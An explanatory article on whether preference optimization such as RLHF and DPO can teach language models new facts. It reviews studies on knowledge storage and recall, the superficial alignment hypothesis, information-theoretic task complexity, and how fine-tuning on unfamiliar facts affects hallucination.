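# Can preference optimization teach a language model new facts?

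## How language models are trained, and what it means to teach one a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking one token after another. Anything it can state about the world without looking it up must come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two phases. In pretraining, the network learns only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Part of post-training is preference optimization, which trains the model on judgments that one answer is better than another. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

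Pretraining clearly teaches a model facts. It is less clear whether preference optimization can, and one popular view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining. People often conflate three versions of the question: whether training on judgments could add a fact in principle, whether it has done so in an experiment, and whether it does so in the post-training of ordinary assistants. Establishing that it is possible in principle would not show that it has happened in either setting.

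### One invented fact, several kinds of training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a short biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, has the birth date October 2, 1996. This is a good fact to follow through training because nothing else about her implies it and the generator drew it from 67,200 possible dates.

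In pretraining, the model receives a sentence such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" among much other text. At every position it predicts probabilities for the next token, and the update raises the probability of the token that follows, which is "October" after "born on". The text therefore supplies the fact itself, token by token. A single encounter has little lasting effect. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the ongoing pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and tracked the probability of the facts in them. Each encounter raised that probability immediately, but part of the gain faded as training continued on other text. On this account, a model retains a fact when it encounters the fact often enough for the gains to exceed the forgetting. Continued pretraining,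 a common way to add knowledge later, applies the same procedure to new documents.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers train the model on prompts paired with written answers, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" and "October 2, 1996", so the date still appears in the training text. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt so the model learns to produce the answer and not the question.

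RLHF is different because training may never show the model the correct date. The model gets the question and writes several answers of its own, perhaps "March 3, 1988" and "I have no information about that person". A reward model, which developers have already trained on people's comparisons of answers, gives each complete answer a single score. The update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are the only information that comes from outside the model, so if no sampled answer contains October 2, 1996, nothing in the process supplies that date. Even a reward model that somehow encoded her birthday could reward the right date only after the language model had generated it by chance.

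DPO drops the reward model and the sampling loop. For each question, the model receives two finished answers, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the likelihood of the first and lowers that of the second. If the chosen answer is "October 2, 1996" and the rejected one is "March 3, 1988", the model receives the correct date as text, much as in SFT. Whether DPO presents the model with a new fact depends on where the chosen answer comes from. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) takes it from an answer key and uses the model's own attempt as the rejected answer. If both answers are instead sampled from the model, the correct date may be missing from the dataset, just as in RLHF.

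Many of the cleanest experiments on factual questions use neither human raters nor a reward model. They compare each sampled answer with a key and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Lecture 5* of a course on the subject, Lambert says that the algorithms are the same as in RLHF but the scoring is different. Results from these experiments therefore bear on RLHF, but an answer key contains Anya's birthday, while a reward model reflects what people tended to prefer, including clarity and warmth. A rater who has never heard of Anya cannot tell which date is right. Training with a key also often drops the penalty that holds the model close to its starting point, which RLHF normally keeps. Training with a key is therefore something like the best case for teaching facts. If it improves factual accuracy, that shows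 what the update can do with a truthful signal, which ordinary RLHF may not supply. If a model cannot learn a fact even this way, RLHF is less likely to teach it.

### Stored, accessible, stated

If the finished assistant outputs "March 3, 1988", its weights may still encode the correct date, October 2. A fact is stored if the weights encode it, whether or not the model produces it when asked. A stored fact is accessible if the model produces it with reasonable probability in reply to a question. The usual answer is the one a user gets by default. If a model gave October 2 a probability of 30% and March 3 a probability of 35%, the correct date would be stored and accessible, but the usual answer would be March 3.

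Allen-Zhu and Li found that a language model can memorize facts almost perfectly and still fail to answer most questions about them. They pretrained small models on one biography per person until the models reproduced the biographies almost perfectly, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half. Accuracy averaged 9.7%. It was higher for birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. When each person had five biographies with varied wording and sentence order, average accuracy rose to 96.6%. Probes of the models' internal states suggest a reason. With a single fixed biography, a probe could predict a person's employer only just before the employer's name appeared, after the date, city, university and major. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text rather than to the person's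 name alone, so a question that contained only the name was not enough to retrieve it.

Large commercial models show a milder form of this. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted a fact as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions asked who did X, and two asked what that person did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they didn't write out reasoning before answering. Wikipedia is about the best-covered text there is, so models probably encode a smaller share of facts from more obscure material.

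Researchers can also look for a model's knowledge in its internal activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the intermediate activations of three open models to separate right answers from wrong ones, then applied it to questions outside its training set. It ranked candidate answers better than any score they computed from the models' output probabilities. The relative improvement averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, one question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" highest. The information must be somewhere in the activations for the classifier to find it, though the model may not be able to use it.

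If one leaves lucky guesses aside, accuracy on a set of questions is a product of two factors:

**accuracy = P(stored) × P(stated | stored)**

The second factor is the share of stored facts that the model states when asked. If a model stores 60% of the facts in a test and states 40% of those, it states 24% of the facts in the test.

| | P(stored) | P(stated \| stored) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
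| Before training | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Better recall, same storage | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| More storage, same recall | 90% | 40% | 36% |

In the second row, accuracy doubles although the model gains no facts. In the third, the model gains many facts, but accuracy changes less. Benchmark results from before and after post-training give only the last column, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence of new knowledge. Stored facts do limit accuracy, since this model cannot exceed 60% by recall alone. But using that limit as evidence requires knowing what it is, and every measure of storage can miss facts the model has stored.

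### One answer or many

Experiments on stored facts normally use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from its weights, without documents or search. Experimenters must also choose how to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. It takes little compute, and its output is a fair stand-in for the model's usual answer.

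Greedy decoding is also a coarse measure. A shift of a few percentage points between two rival dates can change the greedy answer from wrong to right, although the model has hardly changed. Greedy decoding also does not always find the most probable complete answer. For example, "March" might be the most likely first token at 40%, with that probability split among many March dates, none above 5%, while "October 2, 1996" has 20% as a whole. Greedy decoding would start with "March" and miss the more probable October date. Gekhman and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind. Choosing the most probable complete answer among 1,000 samples got 22.3% of questions right on average, against 21.2% for greedy decoding.

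The alternative is to sample several answers per question and measure pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers draw n samples for each question, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct answer. This is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. With 2 correct answers in 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. For new facts, the important comparison is between small and large k. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model could already produce the correct answers and training made them more frequent.

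Pass@k has its own weakness, because more tries also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that guessed evenly among 100 universities would name Anya's within 256 tries about 92% of the time, without having stored anything about her. With 67,200 possible birth dates, the same strategy would find hers less than half a percent of the time. Unless there are many plausible answers, a high pass@256 is not good evidence that the model has stored the fact.

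### What would count as learning a new fact

To claim that training taught a model a new fact, one must first show that the model lacked the fact before. Sampling the untrained model many times and never getting the right answer does not prove this. If the model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.5%, 128 samples will contain no correct answer about half the time, and 128 misses show, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 2.3%. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per question from three open models, then trained the models by reinforcement learning on questions about other facts. Among the test questions with no correct answer in the 128 samples, the trained models got 6–13% right with greedy decoding. Some of these may be improved guesses, but the training had not supplied those facts, so it is likelier that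 many were in the weights all along. Gekhman and colleagues found that for 9% of their questions, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet the internal classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate.

The better method is to use facts that could not have been in the pretraining data, which is why these studies use fictional people. *FictionalQA* (2025) builds realistic documents about fictional events, which gives greater assurance that the facts do not interact with anything else in the pretraining text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts Allen-Zhu and Li's fictional biographies because no fact in them follows from any other, so a correct answer has to come from recall rather than reasoning. Real events from after the model's training data ends are a weaker substitute because a model can sometimes predict them.

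A model that has learned a fact should also be able to recall it when the question is reworded. If it completes "Anya Briar Forger was born on" but fails on "When is Anya's birthday?", it has memorized a string. Chang and colleagues tested a model on exact sentences from their invented passages and on paraphrases, and it improved more on the exact sentences each time it saw a passage. The gap almost vanished when the training text itself was worded in varied ways. Phrasing seems to matter less in finished models. Calderon and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on recall of Wikipedia facts, but the direction of the question did matter. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the same direction as the source text, and 74% when the direction was reversed.

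A model that has learned a fact should also be able to state it in free answers, not only in multiple choice. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options, the reversed questions were no longer harder than the direct ones, so models can pick out answers that they fail to produce. This test is especially relevant to preference optimization because a DPO pair is already a choice between two options. A model can meet the training objective by learning to rate one date above another, even if it would never write that date unprompted.

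The last test is whether the model can use the fact in a further inference, such as whether Anya was old enough to vote in November 2014 (she was, by about a month). The companion part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) on knowledge manipulation uses the example of university rankings. A model may store the ranks of Princeton and MIT without being able to tell which is higher. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, each encounter with a passage helped least on questions that required combining several of its sentences. This test is the most demanding, and its failures are the hardest to interpret, because the model may have learned the date but be bad at the arithmetic. A fair version checks that the same model can do the same inference with facts it learned in pretraining.

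## The claim that alignment changes only style

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known answer to where a model's knowledge comes from. It proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment, meaning everything that turns a base model into an assistant, only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. For example, a base model can continue exam papers, forum arguments, recipes or patient explanations because its pretraining text contains all of them, and alignment gets it to write like the patient explanations.

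The claim that alignment changes only style covers both a model's knowledge and its capabilities, such as arithmetic or translation. Researchers have since tested the part about capabilities far more than the part about knowledge, and results about capabilities don't easily carry over to knowledge.

### A thousand examples

If alignment mainly teaches style, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open base model, on this set with ordinary SFT, using no reward model or preference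 data.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Claude's in 46%, and that of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in 58%. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

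People still cite the comparison of LIMA with DaVinci003 and Alpaca, though these systems are long out of date. It offers some evidence about style but only weak evidence about knowledge. DaVinci003 and LIMA started from different base models, so LIMA's lead does not show how much RLHF added. Only the Alpaca comparison keeps the base model fixed. Crowd workers choosing between responses also probably did not check facts, such as whether the museums in a travel itinerary exist.

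### A prompt in place of training

If a base model lacks only the right style, it should be possible to supply that style without training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much alignment changes a model, then tried to do this.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token. The chat model wrote an answer with greedy decoding. At each position, the paper gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and recorded how the base model ranked the chat model's next token. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which open an answer, organize it or refuse. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's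 first choices included the breed's name and most of the details of its weight and length.

That is good evidence that the chat model learned those particular facts in pretraining. The average is less informative, because a fact takes up few tokens. Suppose post-training had taught the chat model the birth date of Anya Briar Forger, the invented person from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and the model gave it in a 200-token answer. Only three or four tokens, about 2% of the answer, would differ from the base model's choices. A model could therefore learn many new facts and change very little by this measure.

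In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the same 1,011-token prompt before every question. It contained general instructions about being helpful and honest, plus three example questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 scored most of the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT scored the answers to safety questions. Mistral-7B with the prompt averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with the prompt averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF-trained version. Llama-2-7B with the prompt scored slightly below its tuned version, at 4.33 compared with 4.47.

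This result bears more directly on facts, because the prompt contains no information about most of the questions. If a prompted base model correctly answers a question about some company or dog breed, it must have learned the answer in pretraining. The prompted Mistral-7B also scored higher on factuality alone, at 4.50 against 4.29. In one case, fine-tuning seems to have made the model lose a fact. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the prompted base model gave the new name, Meta, while the fine-tuned version denied any change. Lin and colleagues read this as forgetting, although one wrong answer cannot show whether the fact was lost from the weights or only became harder to retrieve. They also cautioned that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning.

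The prompt did worse on a harder test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more base models with MT-Bench, a benchmark that follows each question with a second one. The base model of GPT-4 scored 6.50 out of 10 with the prompt, while GPT-4 itself scored 8.99. Most of the gap came from the follow-up questions (5.04 against 9.03), for which the prompt included no examples. On first questions, the scores were 7.96 and 8.96. Adding good examples to the prompt helped, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

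Zhao and colleagues also tested the prompt with parts removed. On first questions, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.52 with no examples, 6.99 with the three examples, and 6.94 with only the answers from those examples. A few answers without their questions can convey little except style, so this result fits the hypothesis quite well. The remaining gap to tuned models is harder to interpret, since a judge's score for a conversation mixes style, skill and accuracy.

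### Reasoning keeps improving after style has levelled off

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested models on benchmarks with right answers instead of judging their conversations. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, from 100 to as many as 10,000, for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require two linked facts. Accuracy rose approximately as a power of the number of examples and showed no sign of levelling off at a thousand.

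Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. They concluded that the hypothesis describes style well but is otherwise an oversimplification.

Their next comparison casts doubt on the kind of evidence LIMA relied on. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time, apparently because the LIMA copy wrote in the style of a chatbot. A reward model trained on judgments like these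 would learn the same preference.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could teach new facts, which few others in this debate did. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote two questions about each. The first was a direct question about the fact, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The second required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, with answers that described the event, and then tested it on both kinds.

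| | Direct, before | Direct, after | Two-step, before | Two-step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| Model first tuned on multi-step questions | 32% | 81% | 27% | 55% |

The direct questions in the test were the same ones the model had trained on, so the rise to 65% or 81% could come from memorizing strings. The two-step questions are better evidence because the model had not trained on them. But the model that had practised multi-step questions got 32% of the direct questions right before it saw any of the news, presumably in part by guessing, since Miley Cyrus, for example, is a plausible guess for a hit song in 2023.

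Even so, guessing is unlikely to explain gains this large. SFT can add facts, although models learn unfamiliar ones slowly, so the claim that models get all their knowledge from pretraining is wrong as a statement about what fine-tuning can do. Zhou and colleagues made the weaker claim that alignment as normally practised adds almost no knowledge, and results from 100 deliberately chosen news events do not contradict it. Raghavendra and colleagues used only SFT and left RLHF to later work.

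In Llama-3's official chat version, post-training controlled whether the model would state a fact at all. The model performed poorly when trained on the news because its post-training had taught it to refuse questions about events after its cutoff. Raising the learning rate to overcome the refusals damaged its other behavior.

### How much the last layer can do

Another way to ask whether alignment is superficial is to confine it to a shallow part of the network. At each position, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. Its last layer, a single matrix *W*, then converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze all the earlier layers of the Llama-2 base models and trained only a correction to this matrix, so that the scores became

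**(W + ΔW) h**

Chen and colleagues adjusted ΔW until the base model's next-token probabilities matched those of Llama-2-Chat as closely as possible. The hidden states still came from the base model, so any improvement had to come from choosing tokens differently based on the same hidden states. They called whatever this recovered "superficial knowledge."

The adjusted base models did as well as the chat models on safety and toxicity, giving no harmful or toxic answers in the tests. The results were more mixed on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the share of the chat model's improvement that the output layer reproduced.

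| | Base | Output layer only | Chat | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |

One of their examples, a problem that asks for the total of a bakery bill, shows where the method falls short in mathematics. The plain base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. The adjusted base model sets out the steps as the chat model does and correctly calculates the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but it gives their sum as $894. The chat model gives the correct sum, $694. Where the chat model wrote the 6, the base model's top-ranked token was 8. That one token made the answer wrong, but in a count like Lin and colleagues' it would be only one changed position among more than a hundred.

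TruthfulQA cannot show whether the gap in the 13B model comes from knowledge that alignment added. Changes to the earlier layers might also help the chat model retrieve what the base model had stored, or make it less likely to repeat a popular error. A change confined to the last layer could still add facts. In Llama-2-7B, the last layer's matrix has about 131 million entries, enough in principle to link thousands of names to arbitrary dates. The experiment shows how deep in the network alignment has to reach, not whether it adds information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that post-training mostly changed how models turn what they represent into answers, but traced part of the change to early layers.

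### Elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF Book, accepts the hypothesis's emphasis on pretraining but rejects the word "superficial". *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post on his blog Interconnects, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the season improving the aerodynamics, often gaining more than it gets from the next chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 between versions, although his team left most of the pretraining unchanged.

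Lambert thinks LIMA's intuition was sound but casual readers took the wrong lesson from it. A few thousand examples will change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but harder abilities improve with much more data. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand math problems improved models more than training on millions of worked solutions had. He reasons that so few problems could only have strengthened abilities the models already had. In *Lecture 1* of his 2026 course, he assigns world knowledge to pretraining and describes preference tuning as modifying whole responses. In its summary of his textbook, the publisher Manning likewise describes RLHF as mainly changing style, tone and format, but rejects the label "just style transfer" because benchmark scores also improve.

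This is a plausible description of how today's models improve, but it is hard to test because almost any gain can be attributed to a latent ability. Lambert concedes that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Nobody can search trillions of training tokens for an ability such as checking one's own work. New facts are easier to test, because an experimenter can invent one that the training data doesn't contain.

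### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of this dispute depends on terms that nobody had defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, noticed that supporters had offered three apparently unrelated kinds of evidence: a pretrained model can perform well after training on a few examples, after changes to a few parameters, or with just a prompt. Each method adds a small amount of information to the model, so the team set out to measure how much.

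They first define a task by its inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, an input is a word problem, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score of a computer program on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task *T* at performance *δ* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program *P* that scores at least *δ*:

**C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }**

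A program that solves 90% of word problems without a language model would presumably be enormous, because it would have to include a good deal of English as well as arithmetic. If the program can use the weights *θ* of a pretrained model, and their size doesn't count toward the program's length, the shortest program that reaches *δ* has length C(T_δ | θ), the conditional complexity. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

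A model is then (*b*, *δ*)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most *b* bits gets it to performance *δ*, that is, if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ *b*. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a model, but a pretrained model is (*b*, *δ*)-adaptable to them with a small *b* and a high *δ*. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold for either *b* or *δ*, so they plot the whole trade-off between program length and performance.

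No general procedure can find the shortest program, so they looked for short ones. Each is a Python script plus a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or extra weights to attach to the model. The model and standard software libraries don't count toward a program's length. The text is compressed with the model itself, so predictable text takes fewer bits. A token the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

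The programs were very short. The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompts, in which the script alone takes up 3,704 bits. If this one was a prompt, its contents took up only about 650 bits. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

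Higher performance can require a much larger program. For Olmo3-7B before post-training, the best GSM8K score reached, 67.6%, took a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, accuracy levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so the program was in effect a complete new set of weights, which is hard to call a superficial change.

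Post-training sharply reduced these program lengths. With the post-trained Olmo3-7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved scores any further on GSM8K or on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple rules such as writing only in lowercase. Scores also rose, with SmolLM3 going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as a precise version of the idea that post-training surfaces what a model learned earlier. In their view, pretraining makes strong performance possible, and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

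Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use their framework to answer critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that a few examples do not produce all the possible improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is compatible with the hypothesis once it includes a performance level, since reaching 72% can take little information while the last few points take a great deal. With a program the size of a single photograph, Olmo3-32B reached 78.4%, and even their largest programs did not improve much on that. The reply is fair, but it turns the hypothesis into a matter of degree. They answer Chen and colleagues by showing that retraining the output layer takes many bits and yields low accuracy. Its failure on GSM8K then reflects the method more than the task, because prompts and small training sets do better with fewer bits. They see no reason to count only what a linear layer can read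 out.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe several limits to the measurements. Failing to find a short program for a task doesn't prove that none exists, so every measured length is an upper bound. They also cannot estimate C(T_δ) without a model, and therefore cannot calculate how much information a model contains about a task. Some of the drop in program length after post-training may come from training on the tested tasks, because the developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. As a check, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

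### What 10,000 birth dates cost

Pretraining text contains many examples of word problems, French, politeness and common misconceptions. Only the news events happened after pretraining, and a model can guess some of them. None of these studies gave a model facts drawn at random.

The framework of task complexity makes it possible to calculate what such facts would cost. The following example is not from any of the papers. Take 10,000 invented people, numbered from 1 to 10,000, and draw a birthday for each at random from the 366 possible days of the year. The task is to give the right day for each number. One day out of 366 takes log₂ 366 ≈ 8.52 bits to specify, so the whole table takes

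**10,000 × log₂ 366 ≈ 85,000 bits**

or a little under 11 kilobytes. This is a minimum, and a count of the possibilities shows why. There are 366^10,000 possible tables, which is about 2^85,157. Fewer than 2^*b* programs are shorter than *b* bits, and each can produce at most one table. Even a saving of 20 bits is therefore possible for fewer than one table in a million.

A pretrained model does not help, because its developers fixed the weights before anyone drew the dates. However much the model contains about calendars and people, it can do no better than give each day a probability of 1 in 366. The number of short programs is the same with the model as without it, so C(T_δ | θ) is still about 85,000 bits. Getting only 90% of the birthdays right still takes about 72,000 bits. Full dates like Anya's, with 67,200 possibilities, take about 16 bits per person.

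Grade-school mathematics needed a much shorter program because it has regularities. Half a kilobyte was enough to direct Olmo3-32B to methods that its weights already contained, and those methods work on an unlimited number of new problems. No method generates the entries of a random table, so the program has to supply each one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that task complexity has no upper limit and that reproducing one fixed string is a special case of a task.

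None of this refutes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which in its 2026 form only requires that models can be adapted to many useful tasks with little information. But the hypothesis is not evidence against adding facts either. It can be entirely right about style and most skills even if post-training teaches a model many birthdays. The amount of information is no obstacle, since 11 kilobytes is tiny compared with a model of several gigabytes.

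The example also complicates the finding that post-training shortens programs. Suppose developers included the 10,000 birthdays in post-training and the model memorized them. A short prompt could then retrieve them, and the conditional complexity of the task would fall from 85,000 bits to almost nothing. Program length therefore drops both when post-training surfaces old information and when it stores new information. To distinguish these cases, we can check the task's complexity given the base model. It was already low for scoring 72.2% on GSM8K. It was 85,000 bits for the birthdays, so the training data must have supplied them.

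So a method can teach arbitrary facts only if its training signal carries enough bits. An SFT example that states a birthday carries all 8.5 bits, and so does a DPO pair whose chosen answer contains the right date. A bare judgment that one of two answers is better carries at most one bit. If the model writes both answers itself and the judgments are the only source of the dates, conveying the whole table takes at least 85,000 judgments, even if every one is correct and carries a full bit.

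## What happens when supervised fine-tuning introduces unfamiliar facts

Developers normally run supervised fine-tuning before preference optimization, and it acts on facts more directly than any kind of preference training does. For a question *x* with training answer *y*, it minimizes

**loss = −log p(y | x)**

Each supervised fine-tuning (SFT) update makes the training answer more likely, even if the model would never have written it itself. If models have trouble learning facts from text that states them, they are unlikely to learn them more easily from scores. Preference optimization also starts from the SFT model, so any changes SFT made to the model's factual knowledge are already present when it begins.

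People or other models write the training answers, so these often contain facts the base model lacks. The reinforcement-learning researcher John Schulman and others conjectured that such answers teach a model to make things up, by training it to state things it has no basis for.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, with an experiment that most later work builds on. They started with Google's PaLM 2-S, before any post-training, and took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

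The researchers first had to establish which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question using 10 different prompts, each with four other questions and answers as examples. For every prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, or 170 answers per question in total. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
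|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

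"Unknown" here means that the model never stated the fact in 170 attempts, though its weights could still encode it. Gekhman and colleagues checked the label by fine-tuning the model on other facts. It then answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, so the label seems mostly right for PaLM 2-S. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, got a less clear result with two open models. They fine-tuned each model only on facts it maybe knew, then reclassified all the facts. About 3.4% of Qwen2-7B's unknown facts and 8.3% of Llama-3-8B's had moved up to maybe or highly known, although training had included none of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the models inferred these facts from related ones. Better recall of facts already in the weights would produce the same result, and some of the changes are due to chance, because even an unchanged model gives somewhat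 different answers when retested.

### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. The test questions covered the same 12 relations, such as birthplace or record label, but shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so learning a training fact could not directly help with any test question. When one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, the main reason was that it failed on questions the base model had been able to answer.

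The researchers trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it had learned every example. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. When training stopped there, the unknown facts did little harm, and removing them from the data hardly changed the test score. With longer training, accuracy fell by up to 14 points, and the drop was larger when the training set contained more unknown facts. Long training did little damage when the researchers removed those facts.

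A simple linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86). With accuracy in percent and |D| for the size of the training set, it was

**accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / |D|) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / |D|)**

If a tenth of the training set consists of unknown facts that the model has learned, they subtract about 0.8 points. The same number of learned known facts adds about 0.7. The formula counts only facts the model has learned, so an unknown fact that it has seen but not yet learned subtracts nothing.

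The damage was worst when the training set contained only unknown facts. Each cell below gives accuracy at the best stopping point, then accuracy after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 0.6% → 0.7% |
| Maybe known only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 1.0% → 1.3% |
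| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 0.6% → 3.2% |

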